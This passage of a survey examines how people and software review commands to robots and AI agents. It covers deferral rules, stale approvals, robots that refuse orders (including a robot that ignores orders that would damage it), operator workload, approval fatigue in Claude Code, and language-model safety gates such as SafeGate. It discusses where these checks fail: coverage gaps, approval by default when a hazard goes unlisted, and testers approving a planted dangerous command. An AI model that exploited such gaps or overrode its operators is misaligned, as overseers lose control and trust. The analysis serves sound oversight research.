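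Suppose the policy engine has deferred the farm landing until a staff member looks at the yard. She sees clear gravel and approves. The state now includes her approval, and the engine runs again with the latest wind reading. If the wind has risen from 8 to 11 metres per second while she was looking, the engine refuses the landing despite her approval. She can supply a missing fact, but she can't override the wind limit unless a rule lets her.

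This protects against a hurried or badly informed approval. It also makes the override explicit, because the rules must state who may exceed the wind limit and under what conditions. The disadvantage is that when a rule is wrong, a supervisor who can see that a landing is safe, and that a life depends on it, still has to find someone with the power to change the rule.

Fatmi tested the design on one computer with simulated requests. The median decision time was about 2 milliseconds, far less than the delay of a video link or the time a person takes to think. The evidence that nobody can get around the check is less clear. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Yet the paper also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal use, which by its own definition means that about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests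 that the test program deliberately introduced, but a check that nobody can bypass should have stopped those too.

### Learned rules below declared ones

People have a different role in *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Australian National University for robots that learn local requirements from corrections. Planning and learning programs can propose actions, but only a separate program, the supervisor, can send them to the robot. The rules people declare for a site apply to every proposal. A learned proposal can't relax a declared rule, and a physically successful action can't remove a prohibition. CRAFT therefore has its own fixed precedence rule, which puts declared rules above learned ones.

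The learned rules are uncertain because corrections are often ambiguous. In the paper's example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second. Zhang and colleagues call the range of situations a correction should cover its "reach".

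A person who objects to one glass has thus created a rule without knowing what it is. CRAFT limits the damage by preventing that rule from overriding a declared one, but the robot could still refuse good places for the glass or accept bad ones that no declared rule covers. All the evidence comes from simulations with artificial feedback. The only study of mistakes that cause unequal harm failed its validity check, and the paper makes no claim about safety.

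### A specialist who signs the orders

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California had a human make the decision before the robot left. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) plans a mission for an unmanned underwater vehicle, a kind of robot that can sometimes operate at sea for months without human intervention. The vehicle searches Area A, takes a sample if the search succeeds, searches Area B, meets another vehicle and returns to base. The researchers wrote the orders in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, in a form they claim non-programmers can read.

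A senior mission specialist tests the orders by answering the program's questions, such as whether a search succeeded, in every possible way. This is feasible because the orders contain no loops; the basic mission has only six possible sequences of answers. Once satisfied, the specialist approves the orders, and programmers translate them for the vehicle. The specialist could then be the only person legally accountable for errors in the orders, while other named people would be accountable for the code at each later stage.

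Even in the simple mission, if the vehicle fails to collect a sample in Area A, it goes home without trying Area B. According to the paper, this may have been a mistake in the original orders, but only a higher authority could say. Testing can't settle the question because it shows only what the orders will do, so someone still has to know their purpose.

The paper then adds ethical constraints. Before carrying out each stage, the program checks "Ethical execution possible?" and follows a different path if the answer is no. The program now has eight yes-or-no questions, which could give 256 combinations, but most sequences end early. The paper reports that 19 sequences are possible and that an examination of all of them found the constraints correctly built in.

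Their printed example contradicts this. The written constraint and the published program both send the vehicle straight to its meeting with the other vehicle if it can't search Area A ethically. In the published test, however, a "no" at Area A sends the vehicle to search Area B. Counting the branches gives 18 sequences for the published program and 19 for one that goes on to Area B. They seem to have tested a different version from the one they printed, and their review didn't catch the difference. Exhaustive testing is useful only if the tester compares each result with the intended rule and the approved orders are the ones loaded onto the vehicle.

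The orders also contain no command for the vehicle to carry out after an abort. If it stops the mission at Area B for ethical reasons, some other part of its software must determine where it goes next.

A later position paper, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), added no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions to the orders. Each stage now returns "success", "failure" or "constraint". "Constraint" can mean that finishing the stage would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle can't tell whether it succeeded. These situations may need different responses, so one label for them all could hide information that the accountable person would want.

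Approving orders in advance suits a vehicle without a constant connection. The specialist has time to think and doesn't depend on a delayed picture, but must approve the mission without seeing the conditions the vehicle will face.

### Approvals that arrive too late

Even when the drone has a connection, an old approval can cause trouble. Suppose a reviewer approves a landing, but the order is slow to arrive. Meanwhile a child runs into the yard and someone halts the drone. The child leaves, the drone resumes, and then the order to land arrives. The order is genuine and comes from an authorised person. The drone has never used it, so a rule against reusing old codes wouldn't stop it.

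In *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans a robot's route while a smaller, faster model can do the steering. The system gives the current permission to move a version number, which increases whenever the system revokes or replaces the permission. Every movement command carries the version number of the permission under which a program issued it. A filter on the robot accepts a command only if its number matches the current one, the program that issued it still holds the permission, and other conditions are met.

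If the landing order carried number 7 and the halt raised the number to 8, the drone would reject the order no matter when it arrived. Under this scheme, restarting a robot requires fresh observations and a new permission as well as clearing the alarm, so whoever grants the permission has a reason to look again.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a Go2, a four-legged robot. They delayed a model's reply during a hazard, sent an outdated command and then cleared the hazard. The robot accepted an outdated command in 1 of 30 trials with the full system, compared with 11 of 30 for a planner with the same tools but no system for managing permissions. The figure rose to 6 of 30 when the full system handled stops at the next regular step instead of immediately, because a version number protects the robot only once the number has changed.

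The one failure still matters because the rule as written should have blocked every outdated command. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

Fatmi uses expiry times as well as revocation. A drone that receives approvals over an unreliable link needs both, because they cover different dangers. An expiry time protects against a change that nobody noticed, such as a trailer parked in the yard after the photograph was taken. Revocation works at once, but someone or something must notice the danger first.

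### Robots that refuse

The robot's own computer can also reject a command that a remote reviewer has approved. Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction at Tufts University, argues for giving robots this ability in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, published in The Conversation. He imagines an owner ordering a car to reverse while a dog sleeps behind it, and someone telling a kitchen robot to lift a knife and walk forward while a chef stands in front of it. Both commands are ordinary, but they are dangerous here because the sender may not have noticed the dog or the chef.

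Scheutz and Gordon Briggs built an early version of such a mechanism, which they describe in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* as initial work and show in one simple scenario. According to Big Think's *Teaching Robots the Most Powerful Word in the English Language*, the robot goes through a list of conditions, beginning with whether it knows how to do the task and whether it is physically able to. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams later added, in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (2022), that the robot must determine whether the person is authorised and whether it should comply, and must give reasons when it refuses. A reason such as "there is a dog behind the car" helps a distant sender, who can then check it.

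The robot's general rule permits it to disobey an instruction if obeying could possibly cause harm. Almost any movement could possibly cause harm, so the robot would nearly always have permission to refuse. The rule also doesn't require it to refuse, even when the harm is nearly certain. A designer must still decide how likely and how serious the harm has to be before the robot refuses. Scheutz accepts that his programs are a long way from handling his own examples.

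Adding an on-board check also changes which decision takes precedence. If a command needs approval from both the server and the robot, a refusal from either overrides the other's approval, even if nobody wrote that rule. This is sensible when a dog is behind a car, but less so when the robot is protecting itself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, the Tufts robot ignores orders that would damage it. A fire crew might gladly lose a drone to find someone in a burning house, and would need a way to overrule its refusal.

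Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such an override for armed military robots. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype program that limits a robot's use of lethal force according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that the governor checks whether a human has created an obligation to engage a target and whether any rule prohibits it. The robot therefore cannot fire just because no rule prohibits it.

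Each stored constraint has a logical form for the software, a description in words, and a flag that marks whether it is active. The description lets another program, the responsibility advisor, explain a refusal to the operator. Whoever sets the flags can select the rules that matter for a mission, but could also switch off a prohibition without editing it.

People can override the governor in either direction, but stopping the robot is easier than making it fire, because a mistaken shot can't be undone. Arkin compares the override that stops the robot to a big red button marked "don't shoot". If the robot refuses to fire and the operator insists, the responsibility advisor explains the refusal and two people must approve the use of the weapon. The supervisor at the farm, by contrast, could approve a refused command alone.

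Arkin's group also developed a prototype for advising operators before a mission, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said he believed the same framework could govern service robots, and that his group had already developed a version for managing the relationship between patients and their carers. Neither prototype shows how well operators would use the override under pressure, and two people who see the same misleading picture could easily make the same mistake.

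### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these systems is that no one can write a rule for every situation. Scheutz's essay gives the example of a robot that may throw a ball to a child who is playing catch, but shouldn't throw it out of a window into a busy street. A child could try to trick the robot by standing in front of an open window, asking for the ball and ducking.

The rules don't have to cover every case if the software can recognise unclear ones and defer them to a person. For example, if someone orders a delivery drone to hover and film a flooded road, and no rule covers filming, the software can hold the command and ask a person. It can do the same when two rules conflict or a sensor reading is missing.

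The reply is much weaker when a command fits the rules but the situation is unexpected. When a child asks the robot with the ball for a throw, a clear rule about playing catch applies, so the robot has no reason to ask anyone. Deferral catches commands that the rule-writer never imagined, but it can miss cases like this one. Narrower permissions would help, because more situations would fall outside them, but the robot would also ask more questions.

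Whoever sets the points a robot gains or loses for its actions and questions determines how often it consults a person. Zhang and colleagues give their simulated robot one point for an acceptable action, and deduct one point for an unacceptable action and half a point for a question. If the robot can act correctly once it has the answer, asking earns it half a point overall, so it should ask whenever its best guess has less than a 75% chance of being acceptable. If a wrong action lost it 20 points, that threshold would rise to about 98%.

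In the simulations, the new learning method asked fewer questions than language-model agents with a lasting memory, but some of those agents took fewer wrong actions and succeeded more often after the requirements changed.

Deferral also requires that the robot can wait and that a remote person can see enough to judge. Under Fatmi's scheme, that person can reject a deferred action for a reason the rules don't cover. Approving an action for such a reason is harder, because the system applies the rules again and may block it.

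The ethical question in the Naval Postgraduate School's orders has a similar gap. Testing every sequence of answers shows what the vehicle does after a "yes" or a "no", but not whether the answer is right. Brutzman and colleagues concede that coded judgement can't yet match a person's, but suggest even primitive constraints may be better than none.

They may be right, since a wind limit prevents some crashes. But suppose the farmer pours a new concrete floor in the yard the morning of the delivery. The dispatcher has permission, the wind is light, and the yard is on the list of landing sites. The engine approves the landing without human review unless a rule already requires a fresh picture of the yard.

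## Experiments with people who supervise machines remotely

If the rules had required a fresh picture of the farmyard, a person would have seen the new concrete floor before the drone landed on it. She might have realised that the concrete was still wet, or might have seen a flat grey surface and approved the landing. Researchers have studied how airline pilots, students, military officers and, most recently, software testers miss problems like this.

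### Pilots who approved flawed plans

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each containing a different conflict, while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation proposed goals and actions that the pilots could refuse, so this was approval by consent.

In some descents, the instruction contained conflicting goals. For example, a controller might tell a pilot to lose height quickly and slow down, when the aircraft could do only one of these at a time. In others, the instruction made sense but the automation carried it out inappropriately. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, point out that earlier research had not examined faulty execution, although their own survey suggested that it was important.

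The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially when they were short of time, so they let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting faulty execution, and most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A reviewer at the farm could make the same mistake if she approved a landing in the yard and the software also chose a new approach over the lambing sheep, because the request would have led her to check only the yard.

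Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what those systems would do next. Prediction matters because reviewers approve an action before it happens. If a display shows only the machine's current state, the reviewer has to work out what the machine will do next.

The participants were professionals doing their own job, so inexperience can't explain the result. The experiment may even have made the task easier in one respect, because every descent contained a conflict, whereas a reviewer who sees one bad command a month has less reason to look for one.

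### Waiting for a yes or allowing a veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent with exception in an experiment where people supervised up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent did better than both manual control and exception, but that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues found no difference. They also object that both studies applied a single level of automation to flying, navigating and managing the mission, which makes it hard to tell what caused the results.

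Cummings and Mitchell therefore kept the flying and navigation the same and varied only the help with the mission. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four displays:

- a table of scheduled times
- a coloured timeline of the same schedule
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule
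- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds

All four groups coped with seven unexpected events in a half-hour session. With 13 events, the people who received recommendations scored significantly worse than the others. They kept asking to postpone attacks to make the schedule look better, and lost track of what the drones were doing.

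Cummings and Mitchell treat the display with recommendations as the closest match to consent, which makes their result seem to contradict the one from 2002. The match is loose, because the software recommended changes to a timetable and the person still gave every order to fire. The poor scores are good evidence that a recommendation can distract someone, but weak evidence about whether a person who must approve each shot judges it better than one who may veto it.

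Participants also launched eight attacks on targets that commanders had cancelled by text message, seven of them in the busier sessions. People with the veto system made more of these mistakes than people with the plain timeline or the recommendations, even though they scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency not to look for evidence against a computer's recommendation.

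They may be right, but the people with the plain table also made more of these mistakes, and no software activated for them. The differences between the displays weren't statistically significant, and with three people in each group, one careless person could have produced them.

It is more useful to compare the results of similar lapses. People who had to give the order sometimes forgot, which left a drone circling over its target. Under the veto system, if a person overlooked a cancelled target, the software could still destroy it. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the veto system may be unsuitable for weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance. Their conclusion follows from what each system does when nobody responds, so it doesn't depend on the count of eight mistakes.

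A veto is also hard to time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this in air traffic control, under a proposal to let aircraft choose more of their own paths while controllers managed the exceptions. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the proposed system, then tested them on it. A controller who steps in early may interrupt a plan that would have worked, and one who waits for clear evidence may have no time left to act. The 20-second veto at the farm creates the same dilemma on a smaller scale.

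### How many robots one person can supervise

A reviewer supervising a single drone could study every picture, but few companies would pay for one reviewer per drone. The cost of remote review depends largely on how many robots each person supervises, for drones and robotaxis alike.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate this number from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person needs to get it working properly again. The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is:

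attention demand = interaction / (interaction + neglect)

The number of robots one person can operate, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out, is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (interaction + neglect) / interaction

If a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could supervise ten drones.

Supervising all ten drones would leave that person no free time, and the drones would have to request help strictly in turn. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit alone would reduce the number of drones from ten to seven.

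They also correct the formula for waiting. A drone may have to wait because the operator is helping another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Both delays go into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect / (interaction + waiting) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same result as the original. If waiting and the operator's reorientation take another minute per drone, the result is 9 / 2 + 1, or 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell count reorientation as part of the interaction, but this doesn't change the result because interaction and waiting times are added together in the denominator.

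| Neglect (minutes) | Interaction (minutes) | Waiting (minutes) | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

To make up for one lost minute, an engineer would have to double the time each drone can fly alone. Helping the operator notice problems sooner may be cheaper.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to the busy sessions of their experiment with four drones. The estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The veto system, which had the most automation, had the smallest drop. Failure to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

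The corrected formula counts all waiting time as the operator's time. This makes sense when she is idle because she hasn't noticed a problem, but when a drone waits in a queue, she is busy with another drone, and the formula has already counted that work. It will therefore underestimate capacity where queues cause most of the delay, though they caused little of it in this experiment. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a rough upper limit, not an exact prediction.

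Waiting time and interaction effort both grow as robots are added, so neither version can use the same values for every number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a person with more robots has more to remember about each one. Neglect time also varies, because it shrinks when a robot has more obstacles to avoid and depends on what someone has decided is "acceptable". An engineer can lengthen it by making the robot slower, so a company could report a high ratio of robots to staff while its deliveries took twice as long.

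The quantities are also hard to measure, because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, then calculate the interaction effort from those two figures. If each robot stays active for ten minutes and a person keeps five of them working, the interaction effort is about two minutes per robot.

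A reviewer's average workload can hide moments when she has too little time to check every command. Suppose three drones announce landings at the same time, and each will land in twenty seconds unless she objects. If she needs ten seconds to study each picture, she will have studied only two when the third drone begins to land. Her average workload may still look very comfortable, because she may have been idle for the previous half hour.

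In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help. In a simulation, 23 people guided automated vehicles through roadworks on a three-lane road. Between one and four vehicles asked for help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. The software could send up to seven requests, but early trials showed that four were already very demanding. In the main study, participants could handle several requests, but their performance got worse.

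The way participants gave instructions also mattered. In one version, they chose among paths that the software offered. In another, they placed a series of points on the road, and in the last, they drew a path by dragging the mouse. At the standard zoom, getting one vehicle through took at least three inputs with the offered paths, seven with points and ten with dragging. Participants preferred the offered paths and resolved the fewest requests when dragging.

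Of the versions tested, choosing an offered path is the closest to command review, and a company would have good reasons to adopt it. But the experiment is better evidence about speed and convenience than about judgement. Colley and colleagues didn't use a dedicated measure of situation awareness, so a participant who understood the road and one who clicked the first plausible path could have produced similar records. Deference to the machine would matter most in this version, because it was the only one in which the software gave people suggestions.

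### Late pictures and sudden requests

Colley and colleagues gave participants in the roadworks study a perfect connection, with no delay, to compare the ways of giving instructions. In real use, delay limits when a remote person can help at all. The paper cites a study by Cummings and others, who concluded that it would be unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. Taking over is safer when the vehicle is travelling at less than 10 miles an hour or has already pulled over.

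This is because a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, the vehicles' approximate speed when they asked for help in the simulation, covers about 167 metres in five seconds, while one travelling at 10 miles an hour covers about 22. Remote assistance avoids part of this problem because the vehicle controls its own speed and braking while the person thinks.

Colley and colleagues also describe work by Kang and others, who compared image resolutions over mobile and Wi-Fi networks. Sharper pictures contain more data and took longer to arrive, so a better camera doesn't necessarily help. A designer may have to choose between a detailed picture that is out of date and a rougher one that is more current. The detail is probably worth the wait for a parked trailer or an overhead wire, but the newer picture is better for a running child.

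Once the picture arrives, the person has to make sense of it. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people took an average of 81.5 seconds to send a solution after selecting a troubled drone. This included time to recall what the drone was doing and work out what had gone wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure separately because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood.

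Problems went unnoticed for an average of 263.7 seconds, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the length of one lapse or the total for a session, so it shouldn't be read as a standard recovery time. The spread was almost as large as the average. The researchers also assumed that an operator hadn't noticed a problem if a drone needed help and she wasn't doing anything else, so someone studying the screen without touching the mouse could have been counted as unaware.

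A more direct method is to pause the simulation and ask people questions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised ground robots while working on another task. The researchers paused the first trial five times and asked what the person had perceived about each robot, what was happening and what would happen next. The answers show whether a reviewer hasn't seen the trailer or has seen it but doesn't realise the drone will hit it. But the pauses also give people a rest and a hint about what to watch.

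Handing control back can be confusing too. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier study, the HAVOC project, in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events, using a steering wheel and pedals for two of them. Participants complained that they had too little information to control the truck, wanted a view of its whole surroundings, and weren't sure when it could drive itself again. A remote driver who gives up control too early could leave a vehicle with nobody in control.

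### When approval becomes a habit

The clearest figures on routine approval come from software. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command or changing a file, which is approval by consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

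Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate alone is little evidence of whether people are reading them. Testing this requires planting a command that they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request.

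Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fits the idea that repetition makes approval routine, but it isn't proof. The testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have hurt them, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work. Anthropic also used the results to promote a software reviewer that it sells, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, 13.6% is so low that manual approval would not look like a strong safeguard even if the true figure were much higher.

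The experiment also doesn't show why people approved the command. Some may have trusted Claude, which would be automation bias. Others may have clicked out of habit, or read the command without understanding it. A researcher could separate these explanations by presenting the same command to half the testers as a colleague's suggestion and to the rest as the machine's. Neither Anthropic nor Cummings and Mitchell made that comparison, so their results are stronger evidence that people approve bad proposals than that they do so because a machine made them.

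People also use their power over the rules to avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. A user with a standing permission is still nominally the reviewer, but the software applies a rule the user may have written weeks earlier instead of asking. A drone operator's staff might do the same for a busy landing site if their software offered an "always allow" button.

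### Students, simulators and real vehicles

Most of these participants were not the people who would do the job. None of Cummings and Mitchell's twelve participants had operated a drone in service, although nine had some experience as pilots. The 66 people in the study of ground robots had an average age of 23.8 and received $20 each. Colley and colleagues chose people from outside the industry, reasoning that experts might not be the eventual users.

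Students may miss a hazard that an experienced operator would recognise. But expertise doesn't solve the problem, as the Boeing 757 pilots showed, and experienced people have had more time to develop habits. Without testing professional reviewers, we can't assume they would do much better than the volunteers.

Specialists are harder to recruit. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) is a 14-participant usability study of an interface for giving commands to automated vehicles. Twelve participants had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, and two had developed remote-operation systems. The researchers found the first participants through a consortium that builds control systems for automated vehicles. Specialists can spot an impractical design, but they may be more patient with a complicated screen than an ordinary employee.

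Simulators distort the pace of work as well as its danger. Cummings and Mitchell ran theirs about four times faster than real life, and in the busier sessions something unexpected happened every two to three minutes. This is useful for studying overload, but much less so for studying a quiet night shift, when the reviewer struggles to stay alert for the one request that matters. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can reduce situation awareness just as a heavy workload can.

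*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people drove full-sized vehicles remotely, making tight turns between cones among other tasks. They dealt with changing light and uneven pavement, which a simulator might have left out. This made the experiment a more realistic test of steering and judging distance, but the parked vehicles nearby never moved, and 13 of the 18 participants had little or no experience of remote driving. The study can't establish how the same people would drive in traffic at the end of a long shift.

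### Making review easier to do well

One possible remedy is to ask people less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully. However, a user may reject a plan because it is inconvenient or badly designed, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people catch. A larger request also covers more steps that the reviewer never sees.

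Giving supervisors more help on the screen can make their performance worse. Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted busy periods in the next fifteen minutes and dimmed everything else. Predictions for the first five minutes were reliable and later ones much less so, but under pressure people treated them all as equally likely. Showing the uncertainty might have helped, though adding another recommendation probably wouldn't have.

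Letting an overloaded reviewer set some robots aside may also help. Cummings and Mitchell describe one person who concentrated on two of the four drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger zone. The pattern is sensible, though it comes from two people and not a controlled comparison. At the farm, a reviewer could order waiting drones to land at a safe site before the queue became unmanageable.

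Earlier warnings give people more time to understand a problem. Murphy says newer autopilots warn pilots when the aircraft is approaching a limit. She advises engineers not to rely on a remote human as a backup unless they have designed a smooth handover. She also says factories can be more profitable with less automation, because workers who stay involved respond faster and more accurately when something goes wrong.

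That remedy requires people's attention. Anthropic took the opposite approach in August 2026, when it announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would use a software reviewer by default, so most commands would no longer reach a person.

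## Tests of software that approves or refuses commands

Anthropic's software reviewer checks commands for a computer. Robots increasingly take orders in ordinary language, and such orders are hard to match against a fixed list. An order to bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom could mean water for an adult or wine for a child, and a rule about carrying bottles wouldn't distinguish between them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recalls that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English". Language models can now apply rules written in English, so engineers have begun to use the models as reviewers.

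There are also too many commands for people to read. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes robot tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. At ten seconds per decision, a person would need 50 minutes to approve a five-minute task with 300 decisions.

The model that plans a robot's actions could refuse bad orders itself, but early planners rarely did. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which planners rejected only 5–10% of hazardous household instructions. In a 2025 test, even some models that were good at perceiving a scene almost never refused.

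Telling a planner about the rules may not be enough either. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) compares two systems that gave a language model the same prompt, but only one could block a flawed step. The system that couldn't block steps had a false-dispatch rate of 23% and stopped none of eight planted faults. The other sent no flawed steps and blocked all eight faults, although with so few faults its true blocking rate could be as low as 68%.

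Programs other than language models can also have the power to block commands. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), AI models interpret the scene and plan, but a separate check of where the robots could end up has "sole command-approval authority". This suits questions about collisions but wouldn't help with the bottle, where the danger depends on what is inside and who will drink it.

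### The Pre-Execution Safety Gate

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In their system, SafeGate, a language model looks for dangers and a fixed program makes the decision.

The model receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's abilities and whatever the system knows about the person it is serving. It considers the command alone, then with the surroundings, then with the person. Each time, it looks for four kinds of hazard:

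- physical, such as burns or broken objects
- psychological, such as fear or a loss of privacy
- operational, where the robot can't do the task safely
- consequential, where the robot finishes safely but leaves a danger behind, such as a box on the stairs

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything could prevent it, and how certain the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. Its instructions require it to report unknown facts about the person instead of assuming they are harmless.

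SafeGate then tries to match each hazard to a template, which people have written in advance and which sets out the conditions that would prevent the harm. After that, the fixed program works through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
2. Defer it if a severe hazard might or might not be preventable.
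3. Defer it if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer it if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer it if the model is unsure about a hazard of the highest severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise it.

The order about the bottle, an example from Obi and colleagues, should stop at rule 4, and the system would ask what the bottle contains.

An authorised command comes with a "contract" built from the templates. It lists conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and dangers that require the robot to stop. Another program checks the robot's plan against the contract, and SafeGate rejects the command if the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts. A monitor repeats the checks before and after each action. If it halts the robot, the planner can't restart it.

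The fixed program always gives the same answer for the same list of hazards, but a language model writes the list. If the model leaves out a hazard, rule 6 approves the command. SafeGate therefore approves by default, even though four of its six rules defer. On the morning the farmer poured concrete, it would have stopped the landing only if the model had listed a wet surface as a possible hazard.

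Rule 3 also changes who writes the rules, because SafeGate asks the user to create a template when none fits. The owner of a private home might reasonably have that power, but at the veterinary supplier, a dispatcher in a hurry could write the safety condition for her own command, which was the safety manager's job.

### Results of the SafeGate test

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decision stages on a synthetic set of 230 commands for carrying objects, moving around and assisting people. They compared SafeGate with two language models that made the decision directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two existing safety systems that can't defer. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The reported percentages fit 229 commands, not 230: 100 unsafe, 83 safe and 46 ambiguous.

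| System | Unsafe commands approved (of 100) | Safe commands approved (of 83) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 | 33 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Can't defer |

Neither SafeGate nor the two models on their own approved any unsafe commands, but SafeGate stopped far fewer safe ones. SafeGate also did much better than SELP and RoboGuard on unsafe commands, though Obi and colleagues acknowledge that SELP's designers assumed the original order would be safe.

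SafeGate did poorly on ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues count asking for more information as the correct response to these, and SafeGate asked only 28.3% of the time, while GPT-4o on its own asked 91.3% of the time. They suggest that SafeGate could resolve some of these commands by structured reasoning, but accept that its deferrals need more work. If a command lacks a critical fact, though, reasoning can't supply it. SafeGate's perfect score on unsafe commands doesn't cover ambiguous ones.

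Even that score of no failures in 100 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 4%, and it applies only to commands like those in the test. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, but a program that refused everything would have done the same. The trials on a real robot produced only descriptions, not error rates.

Obi and colleagues don't report how long a decision takes. Fatmi's rule check took about 2 milliseconds, but SafeGate has to wait while a language model works through twelve combinations of level and hazard, and it may have to start again after a deferral.

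### Constitutions from science fiction

SafeGate's designers wrote the first templates by hand. Other researchers have had a model write the rules as well. A robot constitution is a set of plain-language rules that engineers include in an AI model's instructions so the model can judge whether an action breaks any of them.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated constitutions from science fiction for *SciFi-Benchmark*. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical decision, and ended up with 824 films, series, novels and scientific books. The model described from memory the important moments in each work, what the machine did, and better and worse alternatives. It then wrote rules to prevent the bad choices and allow the good ones. The whole process produced 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules.

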